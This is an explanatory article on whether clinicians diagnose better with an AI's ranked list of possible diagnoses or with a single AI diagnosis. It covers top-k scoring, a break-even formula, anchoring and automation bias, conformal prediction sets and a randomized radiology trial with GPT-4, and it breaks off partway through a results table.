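# AI lists of possible diagnoses compared with a single AI diagnosis

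## What a differential diagnosis is and how an AI's list is scored

A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually ordered from most to least likely. Doctors make these lists in their heads or on paper. Since the 1970s, developers have built programs that make them too, according to the 2023 trial protocol *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*. A diagnostic AI can return either a list or a single diagnosis.

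Experiments can show whether clinicians make more correct diagnoses with the list or with the single suggestion. Those experiments are easy to misread, because a list of ten has ten times as many chances to contain the right answer as a single suggestion.

### How a doctor forms and narrows the list

*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a 50-year-old man who arrives at an emergency department with sudden, severe chest pain. His doctor will probably think first of a heart attack. Two other emergencies, aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lung), can begin the same way. A doctor who has all three in mind can change plan quickly if it isn't a heart attack.

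The doctor then looks for findings that help tell the three conditions apart. The table in MSD Manuals' *Some Causes of Chest Pain* links a heart attack to crushing pain that spreads to the jaw or arm. An aortic tear tends to cause tearing pain that runs to the back, sometimes with a blood pressure that differs between limbs. A lung clot often causes pain on breathing, breathlessness and a fast pulse.

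Suppose the doctor measures the man's blood pressure in both arms and finds a clear difference. To update the list using Bayes' theorem, we multiply each condition's starting probability by the chance that a patient with that condition would have this difference, then rescale the results to total 100%. The numbers here are invented.

| Condition | Before | Chance of unequal pressures | Product | After |
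|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 60% | 5% | 0.030 | 35% |
| Lung clot | 15% | 5% | 0.0075 | 9% |
| Aortic tear | 10% | 40% | 0.040 | 47% |
| Anything else | 15% | 5% | 0.0075 | 9% |

One measurement has made the tear the most likely diagnosis, but the heart attack is still a serious possibility. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (National Academies, 2015) accepts that most clinicians will never do this calculation at the bedside, but the same logic can guide them informally.

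The doctor keeps testing until one diagnosis is clearly the most likely, though treatment can start before the diagnosis is certain. A blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, is the most accurate early marker of heart injury, according to *Chest Pain Evaluation*, a summary from the American Academy of Family Physicians. A chest X-ray may suggest a tear in the aorta, but a normal X-ray cannot rule one out, so the doctor orders a CT scan of the aorta. In the last step, which the National Academies' committee calls verification, the doctor checks that the leading diagnosis accounts for the signs and symptoms and fits the patient.

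An AI's list usually ranks diagnoses by how likely they are, which can differ from how dangerous they are. The 2021 chest pain guideline from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (ACC/AHA) reports that only 5.1% of emergency chest-pain patients have an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a closely related condition), and more than half have a cause outside the heart. The guideline still gives first priority to the life-threatening causes. An aortic tear at rank 4 (fourth on the list) may be correctly placed by probability and still be the first diagnosis to exclude.

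### How an AI produces a list

An image classifier is a program that its developers train on labelled pictures, of skin lesions for instance, to recognise a fixed set of diseases. For a new picture it computes a score z for each disease and, in the usual design, converts the scores into probabilities:

p(disease i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

The results, which researchers call multiclass probabilities when they show them together, always add up to 1. Sorting them from largest to smallest gives a ranked list of diagnoses. Keeping only the largest gives a single suggestion, which is the same as the first diagnosis on the list.

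When a model can choose only from a fixed set of diseases, a patient whose disease is not in the set still gets a probability for every disease in it, with a wrong one ranked first. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with written cases instead of images. The models tested gave a probability for each option on a fixed list, and the 70 cases had 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses each. In 18 cases, the list omitted the reference diagnosis, meaning the diagnosis that a study treats as correct, so every option was wrong.

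Even within the set, the probabilities may be inaccurate. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the answers are correct, so nine in ten diagnoses given a probability of 90% should be correct. Jev, one of the menu models, came close to this on examination questions, where 98.5% of its answers with a probability of 0.90 or above were correct. On the diagnostic cases the figure was 84.6%, though only 13 answers had a probability that high.

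A language model writes text piece by piece instead of choosing from a fixed set of diagnoses, and it writes a list when asked for one. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023) asked their model "What are the top 10 most likely diagnoses?" and told it to "try to cover many unique possibilities". Their sample output runs from Sézary syndrome, a rare lymphoma that affects the skin, at rank 1 to lupus at rank 10. The list has ten entries because the prompt asked for ten, and some of the lower ones may be there because it asked for variety. A diagnosis at rank 3 is the third one the model wrote, and no step of the procedure calculates how probable that disease is in this patient.

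Researchers can also ask a model for probabilities, but the model generates these as text, like the rest of its answer. Madrid-García and colleagues call such figures self-reported estimates and cite earlier work in which the stated confidence of all ten systems exceeded their accuracy. In *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark, models give four diagnoses with probabilities that add up to 1. Several models gave substantial probability to clinically unacceptable diagnoses, even when a plausible one was also on the list. Asking the same question many times and counting the answers doesn't solve the problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model can be perfectly consistent and still systematically wrong.

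If a tool's probabilities are poorly calibrated, its designers can hide them from users. *Aletheia* (2026), a diagnosis tool for clinics with few resources, gave probabilities that differed from the observed frequencies by about 27 percentage points on average (a calibration error of 0.275). Its interface therefore shows rank order, a proportional bar and a severity label instead of the numbers.

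Classifiers do not always give better-calibrated probabilities than language models. Madrid-García and colleagues found no practical calibration advantage for the menu models over GPT-6 Sol, a language model that wrote out its probabilities on request.

A language model's single suggestion may differ from the first entry of its list, since the two can come from separate requests. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 was right in 15 of 20 radiology cases when asked for one diagnosis. When asked for five, it listed the right one first in 13 cases. A difference of two cases could easily be chance, but an experiment that compares a model's list with its single suggestion may be comparing answers that differ in quality as well as format.

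### Scoring ten invented cases

Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the first k entries of a list:

top-k accuracy = (cases with the reference diagnosis at rank k or better) / (all cases)

The table below lists ten invented patients with chest pain. An AI ranked five possible diagnoses for each patient. A clinician saw that list and wrote three diagnoses in order, and her first counts as her final diagnosis. Pericarditis is inflammation of the sac around the heart.

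| Case | Reference diagnosis | AI's list, ranks 1 to 5 | Clinician's answers, final diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heart attack | heart attack; lung clot; aortic tear; acid reflux; pericarditis | heart attack; aortic tear; lung clot |
| 2 | heart attack | heart attack; acid reflux; pericarditis; muscle strain; lung clot | heart attack; acid reflux; muscle strain |
| 3 | lung clot | lung clot; pneumonia; heart attack; pericarditis; muscle strain | lung clot; pneumonia; heart attack |
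| 4 | acid reflux | acid reflux; heart attack; stomach ulcer; muscle strain; gallstones | heart attack; acid reflux; stomach ulcer |
| 5 | aortic tear | heart attack; aortic tear; lung clot; pericarditis; acid reflux | aortic tear; heart attack; lung clot |
| 6 | lung clot | pneumonia; heart attack; lung clot; muscle strain; pericarditis | pneumonia; lung clot; heart attack |
| 7 | pericarditis | heart attack; lung clot; acid reflux; muscle strain; pericarditis | heart attack; lung clot; acid reflux |
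| 8 | aortic tear | heart attack; acid reflux; pericarditis; muscle strain; stomach ulcer | heart attack; acid reflux; pericarditis |
| 9 | collapsed lung | lung clot; pneumonia; muscle strain; heart attack; pericarditis | collapsed lung; lung clot; pneumonia |
| 10 | shingles | muscle strain; heart attack; acid reflux; lung clot; pericarditis | gallstones; muscle strain; heart attack |

The AI ranks the reference diagnosis first in 4 of the 10 cases (1 to 4), so its top-1 accuracy is 40%. The reference diagnosis is second in case 5 and third in case 6, which makes top-3 accuracy 60%, and fifth in case 7, which makes top-5 accuracy 70%. The clinician's final diagnosis is right in cases 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, an accuracy of 50%.

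Adherence is the share of cases in which the clinician's diagnosis matches the AI's. She matches the AI's first entry in cases 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, so her adherence is 60%. In the other 40% she overrules the AI, meaning she gives a diagnosis other than its first entry. Spitzer and colleagues define both measures the same way but call overruling "overriding". Her overruling corrected the AI's error in cases 5 and 9, replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in case 4, and replaced one wrong answer with another in case 10. Her answer in case 5 was the AI's second entry, so she used its list while overruling its first choice. If a match with any of the five entries counts, her adherence is 80%.

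An omission error occurs when the clinician leaves out a correct diagnosis that the AI offered. The AI's list contained the reference diagnosis in seven cases, and her final diagnosis missed it in three of them (4, 6 and 7). A commission error occurs when the clinician adopts a wrong diagnosis that the AI offered, which happened in cases 4, 6, 7 and 8. Her mistake in case 10 is neither type of error, because shingles and gallstones were both missing from the list.

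Cases 4, 6 and 7 count as both kinds of error because she passed over a correct entry and chose a wrong one from the same list. A single suggestion cannot produce both errors in one case. If the AI had shown only its first entry and she had given the same diagnoses, her omission errors would have fallen from three to one and her commission errors from four to three. A longer list contains more right answers to miss and more wrong ones to adopt, so error counts from a list and from a single suggestion are not directly comparable, though the accuracy of the final diagnosis can be compared.

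A match between a doctor's diagnosis and one on the AI's list is also weak evidence that the list influenced the doctor. In the experiment by Harada and colleagues, 55.1% of the diagnoses from doctors who never saw the AI's list were on it.

### What changes when the rule changes

Suppose a study counts a case as correct if any of the clinician's three answers is right. Cases 4 and 6 now count as correct, so her accuracy rises from 50% to 70% and her omission errors drop from three to one, even though her knowledge hasn't changed.

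The clinician scores higher than the AI when each gives one answer (50% to 40%) and when each gives three (70% to 60%). Comparing the AI's top-5 accuracy of 70% with her single-answer accuracy of 50% is unfair because the AI gets five answers and she gets one, so it would be a mistake to conclude from those figures that the AI is the better diagnostician.

Published scores vary widely with how many of the listed diagnoses are counted. The model that McDuff and colleagues tested ranked the correct diagnosis first in 29.2% of cases and among its first ten in 59.1% of the same cases. In *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* (2024), GPT-4 had the correct diagnosis among its first three in 42% of cases and somewhere in its list in 68%. The 59.1% and 68% figures aren't comparable to the accuracy of a doctor who had to give a single diagnosis.

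Even when both sides are scored by the same rule, it can favour one of them if their lists differ in length. Harada and colleagues allowed up to three answers. McDuff and colleagues allowed three to ten, and their clinicians listed a median of six diagnoses unaided and eight with the language model. Some of the improvement in top-10 accuracy could come from the two extra guesses. *ChatGPT's diagnostic performance based on textual vs. visual information* (2024) describes a cleaner design, in which two radiologists wrote three candidates for each case and then chose one as final, so the researchers could score each reader on both the list and the final choice.

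Scoring a list also requires deciding what counts as a match. If the reference diagnosis is Sézary syndrome and the list has "cutaneous T-cell lymphoma", the broader family to which it belongs, a strict judge would mark it wrong. McDuff and colleagues had specialists grade closeness on a five-point scale, with 5 for the correct diagnosis and 4 for something very close, and separately had another language model answer yes or no to whether each entry matched. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) also uses a language model to find the correct diagnosis's position in the list. A lenient judge raises every score, and raises the scores of long lists most, because they contain more near misses that can count as matches.

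### The three comparisons

Studies of AI help with diagnosis compare three pairs of conditions, and each pair answers its own question.

| Comparison | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List against nothing | Do clinicians diagnose better with the AI's list than alone? | Whether one diagnosis would have helped as much |
| Single suggestion against nothing | Do clinicians diagnose better with one AI diagnosis than alone? | Whether alternatives would have added anything |
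| List against single suggestion | Which form of output leads to better diagnoses? | Whether either form beats working alone |

Most studies compare the list with no help, so a good result is a reason to prefer the list to no help, but not to a single suggestion. Unusually, Spitzer and colleagues randomized radiologists to a list, a single diagnosis, a reasoned argument or no help, so one experiment compares the list with all three alternatives. McDuff and colleagues randomized clinicians to the language model or search engines, which tests the list against looking things up.

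Subtracting one study's gain from another's doesn't give the third comparison either. The AI's list contained the correct diagnosis in 8 of 16 cases for Harada and colleagues and in 16 of 20 for Spitzer and colleagues. The two studies also used doctors from different specialties, and one group could give three answers while the other gave one diagnosis. Any of these differences could have a larger effect than the format.

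## Why a list could help or harm: the arithmetic and the psychology

Suppose an AI gives a clinician either its five most likely diagnoses or only the top one. Whether she makes more correct diagnoses with the list depends on how often the AI is right at each rank and on what she does with its output. A short formula separates these two factors.

### When a list beats a single suggestion

The values in this table are invented.

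| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p_1 | chance that the AI ranks the correct diagnosis first | 0.60 |
| p_r | chance that the correct diagnosis is at rank r | 0.20 for ranks 2 to 5 together |
| q | chance that the list misses the correct diagnosis | 0.20 |
| a' | chance that the clinician accepts a correct single suggestion | 0.90 |
| a_1 | chance that she adopts the correct diagnosis from rank 1 of a list | 0.85 |
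| a_r | chance that she adopts it from rank r | 0.40 at every rank from 2 to 5 |
| s | chance that she is right when the single suggestion is wrong | 0.35 |
| t | chance that she is right when the whole list is wrong | 0.20 |

With a single suggestion, the clinician can be right in two ways. She accepts a correct suggestion, or she finds the correct diagnosis herself in spite of a wrong one:

single = p_1 × a' + (1 − p_1) × s

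With a list, she can adopt the correct diagnosis from any rank, or find it herself when every entry is wrong:

list = p_1 × a_1 + p_2 × a_2 + … + p_5 × a_5 + q × t

The AI's first answer is wrong whenever the correct diagnosis is lower on the list or missing from it, so 1 − p_1 is the same as p_2 + … + p_5 + q. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

list − single = p_1(a_1 − a') + [p_2(a_2 − s) + … + p_5(a_5 − s)] + q(t − s)

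The list is better when this is above zero. For 100 patients, the invented values give:

| Where the AI puts the correct diagnosis | Patients | Correct with single suggestion | Correct with list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 60 | 54 | 51 |
| Ranks 2 to 5 | 20 | 7 | 8 |
| Not on the list | 20 | 7 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 68 | 63 |

The single suggestion wins by five patients, although the list contains the correct diagnosis for 80 of them and the single suggestion is right for only 60. The list can gain only among the 20 patients whose diagnosis is at ranks 2 to 5. There it gains one, because the clinician would have diagnosed seven of them without seeing the right answer. To draw level she would have to adopt 13 of the 20, or 65%. (Some experiments have measured how often clinicians really take up a low-ranked diagnosis.)

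Solving the formula for the adoption rate at which the two formats tie gives

break-even adoption = s + [p_1(a' − a_1) + q(s − t)] / (p_2 + … + p_5)

The denominator is the share of patients whose correct diagnosis is in the lower ranks of the list, so the break-even rate rises quickly as that share shrinks. The next table changes only the AI and keeps the same invented figures for the clinician's behaviour.

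| AI | Rank 1 | Ranks 2 to 5 | Missed | Break-even adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 60% | 20% | 20% | 65% |
| Weaker first answer | 40% | 40% | 20% | 47.5% |
| Stronger first answer | 75% | 5% | 20% | none |

In the last row, the list does worse than a single diagnosis even if the clinician adopts every correct low-ranked diagnosis. All three AIs have a top-5 accuracy of 80%, so a hospital can't choose between the formats from that figure alone. Judging by the top-1 and top-10 accuracy of the language model that McDuff and colleagues tested, its list would break even if this clinician adopted about 60% of the correct low-ranked diagnoses.

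The formula assumes that the single suggestion is the same as the first entry of the list, but this was not true of the GPT-4 answers that Spitzer and colleagues used. Their single suggestion was correct 10 percentage points more often than the first entry. That gap would lower the list's result by a further 0.10 × (a' − s), or 5.5 patients in 100 with the invented values, which is as large as the difference in the worked example.

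The formula also counts every correct diagnosis equally. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) object to judging decisions this way. They describe a doctor who looks at a photograph of a patient's skin and thinks psoriasis more likely than melanoma. Missing a melanoma is so dangerous that she may still do better to investigate that possibility. A list that leads her to do so could be worth having even if it slightly lowers her accuracy.

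### Premature closure and anchoring

Premature closure is settling on a diagnosis before considering enough alternatives. Anchoring is staying too close to a first idea despite later evidence against it. Spitzer and colleagues give both errors as reasons to expect a differential diagnosis to help, since a list makes the doctor consider other diagnoses.

Psychologists have studied similar habits outside medicine. Shaklee and Fischhoff use the term "truncated search" for checking one possible cause of an event and never going on to the others. Anchoring may also explain a common kind of overconfidence. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reviews experiments in which people gave a range that they thought had a 98% chance of containing some unknown quantity. The true value fell outside the range 20% to 50% of the time. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explained this by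 proposing that people start from a first guess and adjust it too little.

If a wrong single suggestion influences a clinician as strongly, s will be low and a list can help more. Suppose s is 0.15 instead of 0.35 in the worked example. The single suggestion now gives 60 correct diagnoses in 100, and the list matches that when the clinician adopts 25% of the low-ranked answers instead of 65%. Even if she never recovered from a wholly wrong list (t = 0), she would need to adopt only 45% of them.

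But a clinician can also anchor on the first entry in a list, and if she does, she passes over the correct diagnosis even when it is listed third. Premature closure is therefore a good reason to expect that a list could help, but a much weaker reason to expect that it will.

### Automation bias

Spitzer and colleagues weigh these benefits against the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This bias raises a', which helps when the suggestion is correct, but lowers s, which does harm when the suggestion is wrong. Whether it favors a list or a single diagnosis depends on which part of the list the clinician trusts.

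A clinician who always copies the AI's first answer gets 60 of the 100 patients right with either format, because she never uses the other four entries. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two idealised users of a list, who mark the ends of the range. The "expert verifier" recognises the correct answer whenever the list contains it, while the "random guesser" picks any entry with equal chance. With the AI from the worked example, both are right for 60 patients in 100 when they see one answer. With five entries, the verifier is right for 80 and the guesser for 16.

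Real clinicians fall somewhere between these two, presumably nearer the verifier for diseases they know well. To use a list, a clinician must tell its entries apart, and one who could do that perfectly would need the AI only to remind her of possibilities. Because real clinicians can't do it perfectly, a_1 may be lower than a'. Each alternative gives them a reason to doubt the first answer, even when it is right. In case 4 of the invented chest-pain table, for example, the clinician abandoned a correct diagnosis of acid reflux for the heart attack listed below it.

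### Missing branches

In the worked example, t is lower than s, so a completely wrong list does more harm than a wrong single suggestion. The best-known reason to expect this comes from an experiment about cars that won't start.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied diagrams that engineers use to set out everything that could go wrong with a system. Their full diagram had six branches for named causes of a car failing to start (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 delays caused by starting failure and estimate how many came from each branch.

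Two more groups of students saw the diagram with three of the six named branches removed. The instructions told them that the categories shown probably didn't cover every possibility. Anyone who noticed the gap should have given "all other problems" its original share plus the shares of the missing branches. Slovic and colleagues reprint the results in their 1980 chapter, along with those of professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

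| Group | People | Missing branches | Share given to "all other" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | none | 7.8% | |
| Students | 29 | starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | none | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | 16 | starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Some students saw the diagram without its starting, ignition and mischief branches, which together accounted for 39% of the probability. They moved only about 6 points of that to "all other problems" and spread the rest over the branches they could still see. For example, the battery's share went from 26.4% to 43.2%. In a second study, people who saw a pruned diagram also thought that starting failures in general were less likely.

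Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, but their data suggest the mechanics did slightly better. On the same pruned diagram, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability into "all other problems", compared with 16% for the students, though with groups of 13 and 16 people I would not rely heavily on the difference. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

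The original explanation for why people overlook causes missing from a diagram was availability, meaning that causes they can't see don't come to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested it against two others, ambiguity and the credibility of the diagram. If credibility matters, people should find it harder to notice omissions in a list from a trusted AI than in the same list from an unknown source.

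An AI's list of five diagnoses leaves out other possibilities, like a pruned diagram, and usually lacks even an "all other" entry to remind the reader that it is incomplete. A doctor whose patient has shingles may divide her belief among the five chest conditions listed. This is one possible explanation for the radiologists' results with lists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues.

The analogy is limited because the students estimated percentages and did not diagnose anything. More importantly, the experiments compared a full list with a shorter one, and nobody saw a single cause alone. They show that people underestimate what a list omits, but not that five wrong entries mislead more than one does. Five might even mislead less, since five wrong lung diseases may at least make a doctor think about the lungs. For now, we can only guess the sign of t − s.

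### Lists whose length follows the AI's uncertainty

A list of five has five entries whether the case is obvious or baffling. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2005, lets the length vary. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate, α, and the method builds a set of diagnoses that contains the correct one with a probability of at least 1 − α:

P(correct diagnosis is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

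Hullman and colleagues explain the common version, which works with any classifier. Here it is with invented numbers and an α of 10%.

1. The developer collects 19 patients whose diagnoses are known and whom the classifier did not see in training. This is the calibration set.
2. For each patient, the developer computes a score: one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
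3. The developer sorts the scores and takes number 18, because 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. Suppose it is 0.88.
4. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis with a score of 0.88 or less, which means a probability of at least 12%.

The guarantee holds because the new score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks if the new patient comes from the same population as the 19. The chance that it is among the lowest 18 is therefore 18 in 20, or 90%.

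If the classifier gives one disease a probability of 95%, the set contains only that disease. After the doctor found unequal blood pressures in the man with chest pain, the probabilities were 47% for an aortic tear, 35% for a heart attack and 9% for a lung clot, so his set would contain the first two. Before that measurement, the probability of a tear was only 10%, and the set would have left it out. The method treats all misses as equally bad, however dangerous the disease.

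Conformal prediction sets an upper limit on q in the formula, but only on average across patients. The limit can hold overall while the sets fail much more often for one group than for another. Hullman and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee it for each individual patient without extra assumptions about the data, and that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe the guarantee as personalised. The guarantee no longer applies if the clinic's patients differ from the calibration patients.

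The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The real coverage from any one set typically differs from 90% by six or seven percentage points if the set has 19 patients, and by about one point if it has 1,000. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that a guarantee that holds for any calibration size may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on calibration sets that are too small.

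Lower q usually means longer lists, sometimes too long to be useful. In *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance*, Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to chest X-rays with 14 possible labels, several of which can be true at once. To keep the share of missed findings at or below 10% to 15%, the lists needed an average of 11.6 labels. The researchers settled for a target of 45%, which cut the average to 7.3 labels, but the lists then missed about 43% of the findings in the test images. The guarantee held in both cases, but neither kind of list would help a doctor much.

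Results with better classifiers are more encouraging. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) tested models on cancer classification and found that the set contained the correct label in 79.7% of the cases the single prediction got wrong. If the same were true of the AI in the worked example, the lower ranks would hold the answer for about 32 patients in 100 instead of 20, and the break-even adoption rate would fall from 65% to about 48%. One breast cancer patient's set had three labels that disagreed about HER2, a protein that guides the choice of treatment. A doctor seeing that set would have a good reason to order another test.

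The extra entries can also be poor. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets for images of cervical cells with the labels several experts gave the same images. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely classes too.

### What people do with these sets

The clinician still has to choose from the set, and, as Hullman and colleagues observe, the set gives no measure of how credible each entry is. The coverage guarantee controls q but not t or any a_r, which only experiments with people can measure.

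Very few experiments seem to have given conformal sets to clinicians, and a search of preprints and of PubMed, the medical literature database, found none. Banerjee and colleagues used two language models in place of doctors. Vazquez and Facelli (2022), in *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, reviewed 14 papers on clinical uses of the method and found that most research teams worked without input from practising clinicians.

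*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports the most useful experiment with lay people, because one of its groups saw a single suggestion. The researchers randomized 600 online participants to receive no help, the classifier's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set. Each participant labelled 16 photographs, 12 of which the researchers had degraded with blur, snow or frost so that the classifier would make more mistakes.

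On easy photographs, participants were no more accurate with the conformal sets than with the single answer or the list of ten, and sometimes less accurate. The sets had some advantage on degraded photographs, especially when they were short. The formula predicts this pattern, because a list adds little when the first answer is nearly always right. Length was again a practical problem, since about one in twenty sets for undegraded photographs had more than 100 labels, although more than half had at most one. Participants also tended to rely too much on the predictions, even badly calibrated ones.

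In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) randomized 450 people to no help, the model's top three answers or a conformal set, on three tasks. No group received a single suggestion. The two kinds of list were matched for how often they contained the right answer, but people were more accurate with the conformal sets, which were shorter on average, on every task. This suggests that how much a list helps depends on more than whether it contains the right answer.

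In one task, participants named the emotion in a Reddit comment. The conformal sets contained the right label about 92% of the time, and participants chose from the set about 92% of the time, but they were right in only 59.1% of trials. They therefore found the right label in at most about 64% of the trials where the set contained it. They would have scored higher by copying the model's first answer, which was right 67.2% of the time, but they couldn't identify it because the researchers had withheld the model's ranking and probabilities.

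## A randomized comparison in radiology: one diagnosis, five diagnoses or a reasoned argument

The most direct evidence on how doctors use a list of AI diagnoses compared with a single one comes from a radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's list of five diagnoses were right slightly more often than radiologists without AI, and those who saw a single diagnosis did slightly better still, but neither gain was large enough to rule out chance. Only the third format, a chain-of-thought explanation in which GPT-4 argued step by step towards one diagnosis, clearly helped.

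GPT-4's accuracy also differed between the three formats, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### Twenty cases and four groups

The researchers recruited licensed US radiologists through a market research firm. Of the 156 who agreed to take part, 42 did not finish, 11 failed an attention check and 2 were duplicate entries. The remaining 101 averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Losing a third of the sample after consent could have made the groups less comparable if one format drove away more hurried radiologists than another.

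Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients in random order, with no upper time limit and no bonus for accuracy. The cases came from the Image Challenge, a public quiz run by the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each had about 55 words of text and one or two CT or MRI images. Three radiologists on the team had rated the difficulty of a random sample of cases and excluded those that seemed too easy or too hard. The researchers replaced the quiz's multiple-choice options with free-text answers because radiologists don't get a list of options with real patients.

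In one case, a 59-year-old woman had pain and inflammation in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and growths in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye's pigmented layer.

- The single suggestion was metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread), probably from the right eye and "possibly from a choroidal melanoma", which is a type of uveal melanoma. It came with a few sentences of support.
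- The list had metastatic carcinoma first, then orbital lymphoma, orbital pseudotumor, orbital sarcoma and sarcoidosis, with a sentence or so on how well each one fitted. None of the five is melanoma.
- The chain-of-thought explanation concluded that she had metastatic ocular melanoma and gave six headed points in support.

GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis, but one of those six points did not support it. Under the heading "Pathological Confirmation", GPT-4 cited the removal of the eye. Her surgeons had removed it partly to obtain tissue for a diagnosis, and the case text gives no laboratory result, so nothing had been confirmed.

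The radiologists were asked for one diagnosis per patient, and the article gives no rule for scoring an answer that named two. Only fully correct answers counted, so "metabolic toxicity" earned no credit for a patient with manganese poisoning. The results were similar when the researchers gave credit for partial answers. The article does not specify whether the judges knew which group an answer came from.

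A caption in the article makes the scoring unclear. It says that the main results figure, which shows the radiologists' accuracy, uses top-5 accuracy for the list group, and that top-1 accuracy is 65%. But 65% is GPT-4's own score, so the caption probably confuses the model with the doctors. If the researchers did score the list group by this looser rule, its small gain is an overestimate.

### The gains over no AI

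The table gives each group's gain over the 24 radiologists who worked without AI, in percentage points.

| Format | Radiologists | Average length of advice | Cases GPT-4 got right | Gain over no AI (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single suggestion | 24 | 63 words | 15 of 20 | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 0.150 |
| List of five | 30 | 209 words | 13 of 20 at rank 1, 16 anywhere | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 0.446 |
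| Chain-of-thought | 23 | 189 words | 16 of 20 | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 0.001 |

Each radiologist had 20 cases, so a gain of 5 percentage points is one more correct diagnosis per radiologist, and 2.5 points is half a diagnosis. The intervals for the single suggestion and the list both include zero, so neither was clearly better than no help. They also include gains of 9 points or more, so the experiment did not show that these formats are useless.

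Radiologists given the list scored 2.5 points lower than those given a single suggestion. The single-suggestion group was the same size as the group without AI, so the margin of error should be about the same as in the comparison between the list and no AI, 6.5 points either way. The true difference could therefore be anything from 9 points in favour of the single suggestion to 4 points in favour of the list. Given how much the radiologists' scores varied, a trial would need roughly 350 radiologists in each group to detect a 2.5-point difference reliably.

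The chain-of-thought group also scored 9.7 points above the list group (P = 0.004) and 7.2 points above the single-suggestion group (P = 0.040). A cautious threshold for five comparisons is P < 0.01, which the lead over the single suggestion does not meet. The order was the same among subspecialists reading cases in their own field, who gained 13.0 points from chain-of-thought explanations, 7.9 from single suggestions and 3.7 from lists.

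These intervals account for differences between radiologists but not for variation in GPT-4's answers. The researchers ran the model at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes its answers vary from one run to the next. The correct diagnosis came first in 13 lists and was given in 15 single suggestions, but a second run might have reversed those numbers.

In one analysis that adjusted for decision time, the length of the AI's text and the length of the radiologist's answer, the list group scored 4.8 points lower than the group without AI (P = 0.005). I would give this result little weight. The format almost entirely determines the length of the advice, so adjusting for that length removes part of what the experiment was testing. The advice may also have affected decision time and answer length.

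The article also adjusts for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, but it reports those results inconsistently. It gives the chain-of-thought group's lead over no help as 15.1 points, then in the same sentence gives it as 7.0 points, and repeats the 7.0, with the same interval and P value, as the group's lead over the single suggestion. It then gives the group's lead over the list as 3.9 points (P = 0.325), which would undermine one of the main findings. The 7.0 and 3.9 are more likely to be the gains over no help from the single suggestion and the list, respectively, because that would fit the unadjusted results.

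The cases were public, which could bias the comparison with no AI in either direction. Some radiologists in the group without AI said they had used the internet, and a search might have led them to the quiz answer. GPT-4 might also have seen the cases in training. To check, the researchers cut each case description short at five points and asked GPT-4 to continue it. The continuations hardly resembled the originals. By one measure, its continuations of medical passages from Wikipedia were about eight times closer to the original text. This is good evidence that GPT-4 hadn't memorised the wording, but weaker evidence that it had never seen the images with their answers. Either problem would affect all three formats, so it matters less when comparing them with one another.

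### Following and overruling GPT-4

Spitzer and colleagues measured how often radiologists followed correct advice and how often they followed incorrect advice. They also judged whether the explanation was correct. An explanation can describe the scan accurately even when the diagnosis is wrong. For lists, the table shows how often radiologists gave the first diagnosis listed.

| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Single suggestion | List | Chain-of-thought |
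|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
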